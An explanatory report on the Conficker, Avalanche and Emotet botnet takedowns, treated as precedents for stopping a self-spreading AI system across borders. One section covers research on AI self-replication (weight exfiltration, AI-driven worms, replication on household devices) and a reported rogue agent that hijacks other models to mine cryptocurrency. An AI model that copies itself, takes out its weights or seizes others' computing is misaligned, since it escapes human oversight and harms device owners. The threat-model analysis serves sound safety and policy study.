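# Multinational botnet takedowns as a precedent for containing a spreading AI system across borders

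## How botnets work and why stopping them takes many countries

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal banking passwords, flood websites with traffic until they fail, and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A large botnet can include millions of machines in well over a hundred countries, and most of the owners do not know their machines are part of it.

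A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts a botnet's operator off from the infected machines. Police, software companies, researchers and the organisations that run the internet's naming system carried out three of the best-known takedowns, against Conficker in 2009, Avalanche in 2016 and Emotet in 2021. They worked across borders because no single country contained all the parts of each botnet. Researchers have shown in laboratories that an AI system can also copy itself from one computer to another, and anyone who had to stop such a system outside the laboratory would face a similar spread of machines, owners and national laws.

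### From infection to instructions

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next over a network. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the worm sent a Windows service more data than the service had set aside memory for, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory with the worm's own code, which the computer then ran. It also spread through shared folders and removable drives. Once running, it switched off Windows' automatic updates and security programs. Emotet depended more on people. Victims opened a Word document attached to an email posing as an invoice or a shipping notice, and then allowed the code hidden in the document to run, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a release from Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together.

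The software maker can interrupt this step by publishing a patch, a correction that closes the flaw, but a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft issued its bulletin on the flaw that Conficker exploited, about four weeks before the date Piscitello lists for the worm's first variant. A year later, some seven million machines still carried the worm.

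An infected machine is of limited use to a criminal until it can receive orders, so the operator runs a control server, which sends instructions or updates to the infected machines. Most operators write a domain name into the malicious program rather than the server's numeric address, because defenders could take the program apart, find the numeric address and block it.

The domain name system is the internet's directory. When a computer looks up a name such as example.com, its internet provider's equipment usually passes the query to the registry, the organisation that runs all names under one ending, such as .com or .cn. The registry's records list the computers that hold the current address for that name, and one of them supplies the address. A botnet's operator buys the name from a registrar, a firm that sells names, and can change the address behind it at any time. Losing a server therefore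 does little damage to the botnet, because the infected machines will find the next one through the same name.

The directory is also the best place for defenders to intervene. If the registry changes its entry for the name, the change reaches every infected machine in the world that looks the name up. Defenders generally use this to redirect the traffic to a sinkhole, a server of their own, where they can count the infected machines and keep them from reaching the operator. A sinkhole does not by itself let defenders control those machines. Conficker accepted only updates cryptographically signed by its writers, so researchers could see infected computers connect but could not command them to delete the worm.

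Conficker's writers had also prepared for the loss of any one domain name. The worm used a domain generation algorithm, which made infected machines compute a new list of domain names to contact each day. The early versions produced 250 names a day. The writers ran the same code to get the list in advance and needed to register only one or two of the names, while the defenders had to block all of them.

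Two other kinds of company can interrupt the traffic. A hosting firm, which rents out servers, can disconnect the one the operator uses. An internet provider can block its customers' connections to the control server and tell those customers that their machines are infected. Providers are well placed to notice infections because infected machines must report in regularly and wait for orders. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, a group from universities and network companies, point out that this leaves a recognisable pattern in network traffic. Police can seize servers and make arrests, usually with a court's permission. Kepner and colleagues say a whole takedown takes months to years.

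### One infection in four countries

In an invented case, a worm infects the reception computer of a dental practice in Portugal. Each morning the computer looks up a domain name ending in .cl, Chile's country code. The name points to a control server in a Canadian data centre, and the person who rents that server lives in Norway.

The dentist is in Portugal, so the Portuguese police receive the complaint. They can copy the infected disk before a technician wipes it, and Portuguese internet providers can stop their customers' machines from looking up the server's domain name. But the server and the infected computers in other countries keep running, and any of those computers may infect the dentist's computer again.

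The registry in Chile can take the strongest single action. By pointing the name at a sinkhole, it would cut off the dentist's computer and every other machine that relies on that name. But there is no Chilean victim, and the registry may want a Chilean court order before it acts. Piscitello reports that some country-code registries (those that run a country's own ending, usually under that country's law) would not block Conficker's names without one. If the worm computes new names each day, even a one-day wait for an order is a problem, and many of the next day's names may fall under endings that Chile does not run.

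The Canadian hosting firm could unplug the server within the hour, but the operator would then rent another elsewhere, point the .cl name to it, and have the network back by evening. Canadian police may do better to copy the server quietly, since it can hold a list of victims and traces of whoever logs in. In the Emotet case, access to servers overseas gave investigators the addresses of about 1.6 million apparently infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

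Only the Norwegian police can arrest the operator, but first someone has to tell them about the case and they need the evidence from Canada. Even after the arrest, the Portuguese computer would still be infected, and an accomplice with the passwords could keep running the botnet.

The order of these steps also matters. If the hosting firm unplugs the server on Monday, the operator may have destroyed the evidence in Norway by Tuesday, so the four countries need to agree on a day. They also need a lawful way to ask one another for help, which takes time even among governments that get on well. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) records that officials preparing the Avalanche takedown first had to settle worries about sovereignty, because the servers were in several jurisdictions. Real cases involve far more than four countries. During the Emotet operation, the FBI notified authorities in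 more than 50 countries that hosting providers on their territory held addresses the criminals had compromised.

Kepner and colleagues conclude that companies and charities cannot clear botnets from the internet without coordination between governments. They add that governments give little priority to botnets that are not committing serious fraud or wiretapping, which is roughly how the dentist's case would look from Norway. The response to Conficker is a partial counterexample. Volunteers from companies, registries and research groups did most of the work, with support from police, and disrupted the operators' communications. But they could not compel a reluctant registry to cooperate or make anyone clean a computer.

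### Containment, cleaning and arrest

Stopping a botnet can mean containing it, cleaning infected machines or arresting its operator, and an operation can achieve any of the three without the others. Containment means stopping further spread and outside control, whether or not copies of the malicious program remain. Cleaning means removing the program from infected machines.

The Emotet operation shows that containing a botnet does not clean the infected machines. Police put their own file on the botnet's servers, and infected machines downloaded it as a routine update. The file cut the machines off from the operators but did not remove the other malicious programs that Emotet had already installed, so national response teams and the owners still had to do that. Conficker was not even fully contained by this definition. The defenders interfered with outside control, but infection rates for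 some variants remained high in May 2010.

The importance of arrests is debatable. Lyngaas, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, quoted the former Dutch investigator John Fokker as saying that success often depends more on detaining the main people for a long time than on seizing their equipment. Lyngaas also noted that TrickBot, another large botnet, had survived efforts by Microsoft and U.S. Cyber Command to disrupt it. This is good evidence about criminals who can rebuild their business, but it applies less to a worm, which keeps copying itself regardless of who is in prison.

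The three operations used different tools, and Avalanche was also a different kind of target, a network of servers that other criminals hired to run more than two dozen kinds of malicious software. Accounts differ on how many countries joined that operation: INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) gives 30, Eurojust 29, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation* 40. For Emotet, DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) says German and Dutch investigators led the operation, and the Department of Justice adds Sweden to the eight countries that Eurojust lists.

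| Operation | Year | Who led | Countries | Main method | Result | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 2009 | Volunteer group of Microsoft, ICANN (which coordinates the domain name system), registries and researchers | Requests to registries for more than 100 endings, most of them national | Blocking names before the operators could register them | Disrupted control; about seven million machines still infected in October 2009 | Piscitello |
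| Avalanche | 2016 | German police and prosecutors, with US authorities | About 30 | Same-day arrests, server seizures and action against over 800,000 domain names | Five arrests; 39 servers seized and 221 more offline | INTERPOL |
| Emotet | 2021 | German and Dutch investigators | Eight or nine | Takeover of the control servers from inside | Operators cut off from infected machines; other malicious programs still on them | Eurojust; U.S. Department of Justice |

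### AI systems that spread

A spreading AI system runs copies of itself on computers its developer does not control and keeps acquiring more computers. A system that copies itself once and then dies out does not count. Making a copy means copying the system's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the necessary abilities into four: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the computers that hold them, starting up on new machines, and staying on those machines for a long time.

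As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI system sustaining its own spread. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) may be the nearest report from outside a laboratory. It describes a malicious AI agent that recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The agent reportedly hijacks models that other people already run, which is different from spreading copies of itself.

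*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that ran on the machines it captured and, on average, copied itself to about three-fifths of an isolated test network. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic with cheap household devices such as television boxes. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Small models, which could run on such devices, managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported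 that the tests were easier than real conditions because the experimenters had removed some security steps.

An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* was less worried, because the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and moving that much data through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This is a fair objection to the idea of a frontier model spreading across the internet, but it hardly applies to the small models that concern Zhou and Freeman.

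A spreading AI system might also have no person directing it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from AI agents that replicate on their own initiative. It describes extra barriers to self-directed replication, because a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out or recreate its own weights and then find enough hardware. Police can look for the person who released a worm, but a self-directed system would give them nobody to arrest, and there may be no control server to seize either. Zhou and Freeman warn that a self-replicating system on household devices would have no central point to shut off.

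### Would needing help make a state warn others?

A frontier state is one in which companies or laboratories develop the most advanced AI models. Suppose a system escapes from a laboratory in such a state and begins running on computers in sixty countries. The government could order domestic hosting firms and internet providers to act, but it would have no more authority over computers abroad than Portugal has over a server in Canada. If it needed foreign help to contain the system, would that lead it to warn other countries early?

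Zhou and Freeman guess that a replicator on household devices would double in number over a period of days. If it doubled every five days and nothing slowed the growth, a thousand copies would become a million in about seven weeks. Botnet takedowns have taken months or years to prepare, so a government that waited until it was sure it needed help would probably ask too late.

The botnet cases do not settle whether a program's maker would ask for help, because in all three the people asking had not made the program. The German authorities who approached Eurojust and Europol, the EU's police agency, about Avalanche in 2015 were reporting someone else's crime, and asking did not embarrass them. Microsoft came closest to an awkward position because Conficker had exploited a flaw in its product, but it had already published the flaw and had not written the worm.

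A frontier state would be asking other countries, some of them perhaps rivals, to help stop a program that came from its own territory. It could issue a technical notice on how to recognise and block the program, or make a full disclosure that also covers where the program came from, how it got out and what it can do. A government that badly needed help might well send the notice early and put off the disclosure for as long as it could.

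## Blocking domain names in more than 100 countries against Conficker

A few weeks before researchers began to organise against Conficker, a smaller effort to keep domain names from a botnet's operators had failed for lack of money. The botnet, Srizbi, consisted of about half a million machines and sent roughly 40% of the world's spam. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, the company that housed Srizbi's control servers, and the infected machines lost contact with their operators. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) describes the fallback that Srizbi's writers had built in. A machine that could not reach its server computed four domain names and tried those instead, and the four changed every 72 hours. FireEye, a Californian security company, worked out how the code produced the names and bought them before the criminals could.

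FireEye stopped buying the domain names after about two weeks. Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, quotes FireEye's Fengmin Gong as saying that the company had bought a couple of hundred and could not afford to continue. Within a day the criminals bought the next set and pointed it at servers in Estonia, where the infected machines downloaded a new version of the program and an order to send spam to Russian speakers. According to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), about 100,000 machines could reach those servers for some 13 hours before someone in Estonia took the servers offline.

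The fullest account of what came next is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm and later commented on the draft, so its praise for their work is partly self-praise. The report counts the Srizbi effort as a failure that still showed the method could work. That may be too harsh, since the security company Sophos reported that Srizbi had still not recovered months later. But the cost of buying Srizbi's domain names was a clear warning. Srizbi produced four names every three days, while Conficker's first version produced 250 a day, and no single firm was going to keep buying that many at the ordinary price.

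### From the worm's code to a sinkhole

The defenders first had to learn how the worm chose its domain names. The worm's writers had packed the program in two layers, so that anyone who opened the file saw scrambled code. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) explain that their team at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, ran the worm on one of its own computers, where it had to unpack itself, and copied the readable code out of memory.

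Conficker used a simple routine to generate domain names from the date. An infected machine got the date from a well-known website such as Google or Baidu and kept only the day, month and year. It converted these into a starting number for a pseudo-random generator, a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same start. The generator determined the length of each name (5 to 11 letters), its letters, and one of five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info or .biz), and the machine repeated this until it had 250 names. Every infected machine therefore produced the same list on the same day, and researchers could produce a future day's list in advance by entering its date. Porras told Krebs that the team could also skip the mathematics by deliberately infecting a laboratory computer and changing its clock.

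Version B, released on 29 December 2008, used different numbers in the formula and added three country or territory endings, .cn, .ws and .cc. Its lists did not overlap with version A's, so the defenders now had to deal with two lists totalling 500 names a day.

The defenders next had to find out whether anyone already owned a name on the list. Most of the names were gibberish, but a short string of random letters will sometimes match a real company's address. In early March, researchers noticed that on the 13th of the month millions of infected machines would look up a name belonging to Southwest Airlines, which might have slowed or stopped the airline's website. Southwest redirected the name to a sinkhole the next day. Other names on the lists belonged to criminals, and hundreds belonged to researchers and antivirus companies that had bought them to count infections. Some of these buyers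 shared their data privately, but they coordinated little. Someone had to look into each case, and if the defenders could not confirm that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. The Rendon Group found only a few wrongly closed sites, whose owners got them back quickly.

At first Support Intelligence, a small security firm in San Francisco, used its own money to buy about 500 a day of the remaining names, which nobody owned. Other companies later contributed. Piscitello, who worked on ICANN's security staff, records that the participants recognised this as "fundamentally unsustainable". A registry could block the names far more cheaply by withholding them from sale. But contracts with ICANN barred the registries for the most important domain endings from reserving names on their own initiative, and each registration normally carried a fee.

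Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, asked ICANN to waive the fee. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed, relaxed the contract terms as well, and later made the exception a standing emergency procedure. Much of this was arranged in Atlanta on 3 February 2009, at a meeting on the security of the domain name system that happened to coincide with the effort. Three companies (VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar) managed all five domain endings used by version A, and all three had people there, so a few participants could settle most of the matter in person.

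The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group. When Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February, they had already registered every domain name Conficker would try over the next ten days. They pointed the names at six sinkholes and moved the data to the Georgia Institute of Technology because competing companies could accept a university as neutral. Microsoft (2009) also published the names with their dates, so that anyone running a network could block them or search old logs for machines that had tried to contact them.

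### China's registry says yes

Version B used .cn domain names, so the group needed help from CNNIC, the Chinese registry, which has close ties to the Chinese government. Members expected trouble. ICANN staff helped them make contact, and they worded the request with some care. CNNIC replied soon after a public holiday in China, agreeing to register the names in advance. Microsoft's announcement of 12 February listed CNNIC among the participants. Rick Wesson, the head of Support Intelligence, told Krebs that this looked odd given the American government's talk of a cyber threat from China.

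The Rendon Group does not really explain why this was so easy, but the request suggests some reasons. It asked CNNIC to withhold meaningless domain names ending in .cn, which took little effort and gave no foreigner any power inside China. Chinese computers were infected too. The request also came from ICANN and a group of companies and researchers. Several members told The Rendon Group that if the US government had taken a leading role in such groups, it would have complicated and politicised international cooperation.

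China then went further than most countries could have. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that the Chinese authorities took over domain names that already had owners, without first checking who the owners were. In most countries the owners would have protested. China's central control made the blocking quick and complete, but it also left legitimate owners with little protection against mistakes.

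China ran its own sinkhole for the .cn names, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group. A sinkhole's log lists computers with a known weakness, some of them perhaps in ministries or banks, and the group worried about what criminals could do with such a list. Some of the Western companies also limited how others could use their data, so China's caution was not unusual. That caution probably did little harm to the count of infected computers, because a machine running version B tried all 250 of its daily names, and one that contacted the Chinese sinkhole would normally also have contacted the sinkholes behind .com or .org.

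The US government hardly took part. An FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, and agencies from several countries later put people on the group's mailing list, but the agencies could not or would not contribute formally. The US government's computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That slightly understates its role, because government money paid for SRI's research and some members had private contacts in the agencies. But most of those who discussed it said that the government received information and shared none, and many were annoyed to learn that officials had presented their research in classified briefings without crediting them.

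### From eight endings to about 110

The worm's writers responded within weeks. On 4 March 2009, researchers discovered a version that would start generating 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings on 1 April, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). The Rendon Group gives the number of endings as 110 in some places and 116 in others. Microsoft called this version D, but most of the group called it C, the label used here. Researchers first had to work through a new layer of disguise in the code, and SRI published its first analysis on 8 March. According to the Rendon Group, less than three weeks remained to organise the blocking.

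Most of the new endings belonged to countries, and ICANN had never tried to reach all the country-code registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were out of date or were for people with no authority to act. Its staff sent each registry only the names under its own ending. The group also wrote a briefing, which members called a "go pack", on the nature of the threat, the need for everyone to act together and the steps a registry should take. The group could not tell registries who had written the worm because none of its members knew. One shortcut was to work with Afilias, which ran the technical side of about a dozen national endings, including those of India, Belize and Honduras, and could help with all of them.

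The great majority of registries agreed. A few replied that registering the names as the group wanted would break their national rules, and in several other countries the law was unclear. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, an accusation The Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding.

Accounts of the demand for court orders differ slightly. Piscitello writes that some registries would not block the names on their lists without a court order. The Rendon Group says that some wanted an order before blocking a name that somebody had already registered. The latter demand is much easier to defend, because blocking a registered name could disrupt a working business, while blocking an unregistered random string harms no one. It would also have caused the group less trouble, since most of the names were unregistered.

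Some of the domain names Conficker generated were already registered. Version C's names were only four to nine letters long, and Leder and Werner (2009) calculated in *Know Your Enemy* that 150 to 200 of them would match existing domains each day in April. Registries had to check these matches at their own expense, even though ICANN had waived its fees.

The group was also growing too large to manage. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was one of them. The group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the code, registering names and handling sinkhole data. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed approved of the split, and several wished it had happened sooner.

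### How many machines a missed name would reach

A single unblocked name could reach every machine running version A or B of Conficker, but only a small share of those running version C. Machines running A and B tried every name on their list every two or three hours. According to Symantec, each machine running version C made its own random selection of 500 of the 50,000 names and tried them only once a day.

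Suppose the defenders miss one name and the operator buys it. Each machine tries 500 of the 50,000 names, so the operator reaches about 1% of the machines that day. If the operator gets 50 names, the probability that a given machine tries none of them is about 0.99 to the 50th power, or 0.605, so the operator reaches about 39.5% of the machines.

Suppose one registry refuses to block any names. If the 50,000 names are spread evenly over 110 endings, about 455 fall under that registry's ending. An operator who bought all 455 would reach about 99% of the machines in a day, even if the other 109 registries blocked every name under theirs.

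| Names the operator obtains for one day | Version A or B machines reached (names from that version's list) | Version C machines reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1% |
| 50 | All | 39.5% |
| 69 | All | 50% |
| 455 (one registry's whole share) | Not applicable (only 250 names) | 99% |

These figures assume that every machine is switched on and can get online. They show that the new version made the work harder for both sides. The defenders needed far more registries to cooperate, and a single refusal could undo the work of the rest. But the operator had to buy dozens of names to reach half the machines in a day, whereas one had been enough before, and someone might notice a customer buying 69 random names under one small country's domain.

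The older versions left much less room for error, as the group found out in March. According to the Rendon Group's narrative, two names went unregistered by mistake, on 10 and 17 March, and the operator used them to move more machines to version C. In the Rendon Group's analysis chapter, the number is three. The third name may have been missed around 5 March, during the first wave of upgrades. In *Conficker C Analysis*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) of SRI suspected that this wave had also come through the domain names.

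However many mistakes there were, they let nearly a million machines move to version C. In theory, one name could have reached every machine whose list included it. But versions A and B had separate lists, and Leder and Werner report that the downloads they knew of came from names on version B's list, which version A's machines would not have looked up. The Rendon Group blames human error by the volunteers, such as slips in generating the lists, and says most of them had other jobs and little time to check their work. Some members thought that two or three paid staff would have prevented some of the errors.

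### What the blocking achieved

Nothing happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group states that the Conficker Working Group blocked all of version C's names that day. It also reports that a few registries believed their law forbade them to help, which is hard to reconcile with a complete block unless somebody else dealt with those registries' names. That was possible, since Leder and Werner saw that a registrant had taken every unowned name under .to, .as, .cl and .com.mx and was sending the traffic to a sinkhole. Buying names has the same effect as a registry's block, but at 455 names a day the bill would soon have been similar to FireEye's.

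The operator soon no longer needed the domain names. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, SRI, 2009) describes how machines running version C could also find one another by scanning the internet and pass new code directly to one another. Registries cannot block this peer-to-peer traffic because it does not use domain names. The 1% in the table is also less reassuring as a result, because a few thousand updated machines could pass the new code to the others.

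About a week after 1 April, the operator sent out version E through the peer-to-peer channel. It installed a program for sending spam and another that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May. Some members of the group came to believe that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up the defenders' time while the operator moved to the peer-to-peer channel. Nobody has shown this, but the names did keep several hundred people busy.

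The operator lost the domain channel but kept control of the machines that had already moved to version C. For the much larger number still running versions A and B, the blocking seems to have worked. The Rendon Group knew of no upgrade after March through a domain name the defenders had missed, and found no sign that those machines received new instructions. It is less clear how much of this was due to the defenders. The Rendon Group remarks that Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and several members of the working group thought that a determined operator would eventually have found another gap. Publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may have been satisfied with the money from version E.

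The blocking also had no natural end, because an infected machine keeps computing domain names for as long as it runs. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, with mixed enthusiasm, and some later dropped out of the work on version C. Members most often said they would have advised their earlier selves to prepare for a longer effort. When The Rendon Group asked whether they could have handled two such worms at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was no chance. A third thought it had already happened, and that Zeus, another large botnet, had grown so big because everyone was working on Conficker.

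### Six years of cleaning

One member of the working group called the effort to clean infected computers an "absolute failure." At least five million machines were still infected when The Rendon Group wrote its report. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2009, but, like the patch, it missed computers whose owners did not install updates. The working group's contacts with internet providers were haphazard.

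Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied what happened to these machines afterwards, using sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrating on 62 countries. They wanted to know whether national anti-botnet centres had helped. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia had set these up to pass lists of infected addresses to internet providers, which would warn their customers and help them remove malicious programs. Conficker was a good test because its operator had abandoned it, so a fall in infections mostly reflected people cleaning or replacing their computers.

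In Germany a home connection typically got a new IP address every day, while in the Netherlands it might keep the same one for months, so counting a week's addresses would greatly overstate the number of infected machines in Germany. Asghari and colleagues therefore divided the average number of addresses per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. They then fitted a two-part curve to each country's data. The first part rises quickly and levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and the second falls by a constant percentage each week.

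In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, so half were still infected after about a year and a half. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Many countries cleaned up Conficker more slowly than their people replaced Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their computers.

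A statistical test found no significant difference in how quickly countries with and without anti-botnet centres cleaned up Conficker (p = 0.54). With so few centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker took place before the centre opened in 2010. But participants in Germany and the Netherlands confirmed that internet providers had received the Conficker data, so the providers may have decided that calling customers about a botnet without an operator was not worth the cost.

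The differences in how badly countries were infected at the peak were easier to explain. The worst-hit countries had infections equal to more than 1% of broadband subscribers, and the least affected about 0.01%. After Asghari and colleagues allowed for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, the rate of software piracy and the general level of development in computing and communications accounted for 78% of the variation between countries. Piracy mattered more. Other things being equal, a country with a high piracy rate had a peak about 5.5 times that of a country with a low rate, probably because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. This is a correlation between countries, but it fits what The Rendon Group heard about where the infections were. It also suggests that a government wanting fewer infected machines abroad might do well to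 ensure that unlicensed copies get security updates.

Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored every warning and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. The infected machines remained open to other criminals even though Conficker's operator had gone. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, over six weeks in late 2014, and found about 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses in the Conficker logs. Some of that overlap may be accidental because addresses are reassigned, but it was still 6% when they matched addresses day by day.

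## Preparing simultaneous police action in 30 countries against Avalanche

The volunteers who fought Conficker could ask registries to block domain names but could not search homes or seize servers. The German police and prosecutors who led the operation against Avalanche wanted to arrest the people who ran it as well as take away their domain names. They worked on the case for more than four years before the action day, 30 November 2016, and spent much of that time preparing police, courts and registries in dozens of countries to act together.

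### A rented network

Avalanche's administrators rented a hosting service to criminals who had their own malicious programs, some twenty kinds by the German count, and do not seem to have infected anyone's computer themselves. According to *Declaration of Special Agent Aaron O. Francis* (Francis, 2016), the FBI's sworn statement to a court in Pennsylvania, the administrators registered domain names for their customers and relayed traffic between infected computers and the customers' servers to hide its destination. In a chat message that the FBI intercepted in May 2016, an administrator quoted $150 a week or $450 for four weeks, including the handling of abuse complaints.

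An infected computer sent a stolen bank password to one of 20 to 30 first-level servers, which passed it to one of about six second-level servers. From there it went to a central server, which was in Canada for a time, and then to the Avalanche customer's computer. The administrators often replaced the first-level servers, which were the easiest to detect because victims' computers contacted them directly.

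Avalanche's administrators also used a technique called double fast flux. Avalanche's name servers, which held the current addresses for its domain names, answered each lookup with the address of a first-level server and marked the answer as valid for only 300 seconds. The infected computer then had to look up the address again, and by then the administrators could have entered a different server's address.

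Changing the address in this way is ordinary fast flux. Defenders can counter it by targeting the name server that hands out the new addresses. Avalanche's administrators therefore kept changing the name servers too, which is called double fast flux. Only the domain name stayed the same, but many of the malicious programs regularly replaced that as well, using domain generation algorithms.

### Collecting evidence and asking for help

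The German investigation began in 2012, after ransomware had locked large numbers of computers. Investigators found several of Avalanche's servers in Germany and got court permission to monitor them. By monitoring the traffic, they learned which foreign servers the German ones were exchanging data with, so they could map the network and see when its administrators replaced a machine. They also worked out the methods that many of the malicious programs used to generate domain names, which let them list the names in advance.

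The FBI joined the investigation in June 2015. It recorded the connections of more than half a dozen second-level servers in the United States, and at one point saw four of them send over 90% of their traffic to the central server in Canada. In early 2016 it searched the server the administrators used to register domain names and chat with customers, then tapped the chats for about three months. The administrators' contact list had more than 100 accounts.

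One case in Francis's statement shows why the two countries needed each other's evidence. German records showed that a computer in Pennsylvania had contacted Avalanche's servers in January 2015. The FBI traced the computer's address to a state government body, which said by phone that it had paid six bitcoins, then about $1,400, to unlock its files. The FBI then found that the computer contained the same malicious domain name the Germans had seen in the traffic.

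The Germans needed mutual legal assistance for searches and seizures abroad. A prosecutor or court sends a letter of request to another country, whose authorities carry out the search or seizure under their own law. Eurojust mapped the legal requirements, helped to draft the letters and forwarded them to the right offices. A network of Ibero-American legal authorities did similar liaison work with Spanish-speaking countries. Police met at Europol and prosecutors at Eurojust, and countries as far apart as the United States and Azerbaijan took part. The lead prosecutor, Frank Lange, said afterwards that success had depended on quick cooperation "beyond the traditional means of legal assistance".

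Some officials worried that their countries' laws did not let them seize domain names that nobody had yet registered, which Eurojust calls "unborn" domains. Eurojust's cybercrime expert replied that the names would be "born" by the time of the action. Eurojust does not explain how, but registries could have registered the names themselves and pointed them at a sinkhole, as the American court papers requested for some of them.

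The partners first planned the action day for 2015, then put it off until late 2016 so they could identify the people behind Avalanche. During the delay, between February and April 2016, criminal customers of the network attempted eight transfers worth about $630,000 from the accounts of two Pennsylvania companies. The transfers were stopped or recalled in time.

While the police prepared, Germany's cyber security office, the BSI, arranged for victims to be warned. From 2014 until the action day, it sent internet providers more than 4.5 million reports of infected systems to pass on to customers. *AVALANCHE, eine der weltweit größten Infrastrukturen zum Einsatz von Botnetzen*, the announcement by the Staatsanwaltschaft Verden (2016), the prosecutors' office in charge of the case, describes these warnings. The providers could pass them on without revealing what the police were planning.

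### Why a day's delay mattered

According to Francis, the administrators could replace nearly all of Avalanche's infrastructure within 24 hours, and had done so before. Lange said in the Verden announcement that when police shut down one botnet, the servers of the others took over its work until the criminals had built a replacement. If police in one country had acted two days before the rest, the later teams might have found empty servers and suspects who had fled.

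A registry that acted late could have been just as damaging. Rovnix, one of the banking malware programs on Avalanche, generated the same 10,000 domain names under five endings regardless of the date. If the names were spread evenly, each ending had about 2,000. A registry that failed to act in time would have left all of its names for sale, and, as with Conficker's early versions, one could be enough for the criminals to reach infected computers again.

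The US government applied to the court on 28 November, two days before the action, and asked it to seal the papers. The US Department of Justice argued in *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2016) that warning the defendants would make the effort futile. It also argued that the plan needed no search warrant, because victims' computers would work as before and the government would collect only routing information, such as the computers' addresses, not the content they sent.

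The US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* sets out what American registries had to do, with four lists of domain names:

- Names already in criminal use, which registries had to redirect to sinkholes.
- Unregistered names, which they had to block.
- Other unregistered names, which they had to register and point at sinkholes.
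- Names that the administrators used to communicate with accomplices, which they had to transfer and redirect.

Registries could start no earlier than 13:00 GMT on 30 November and could not warn the defendants.

Secrecy also made it harder to avoid mistakes. As with Conficker, some generated names matched legitimate websites, but this time investigators had to identify them without connecting to the sites, in case an operator noticed. In the 2017 round of blocking, prosecutors had to judge 2,542 registered names, excluding those that researchers and others had already sinkholed, and they classified 1,397 as legitimate (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020, *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*). Seizing every name on the lists would have cut off the owners of these legitimate sites, and Le Pochat and colleagues note that getting a wrongly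 seized name back can be slow and difficult.

### The action day

Europol hosted a command post in The Hague, where German officials sat with representatives of other countries and of private companies. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group that ran the sinkholes, had been preparing for 18 months. According to the foundation's *Avalanche* (2016), the final operation took three days.

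Police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting firms took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices reporting that customers were misusing them. The partners seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domain names with more than 60 different endings. They identified victims in more than 180 countries.

Of the 260 servers that went offline, hosting firms disconnected 85% in response to notices, so much of the operation depended on requests. A notice is quick to send and needs no letter to a foreign court, but a firm can ignore it, and it does not give police a copy of the server. Krebs on Security (2016) cites an estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency that the network had up to 600 servers, so the operation may have missed some. Any that remained would have been much less useful once the customers lost their domain names.

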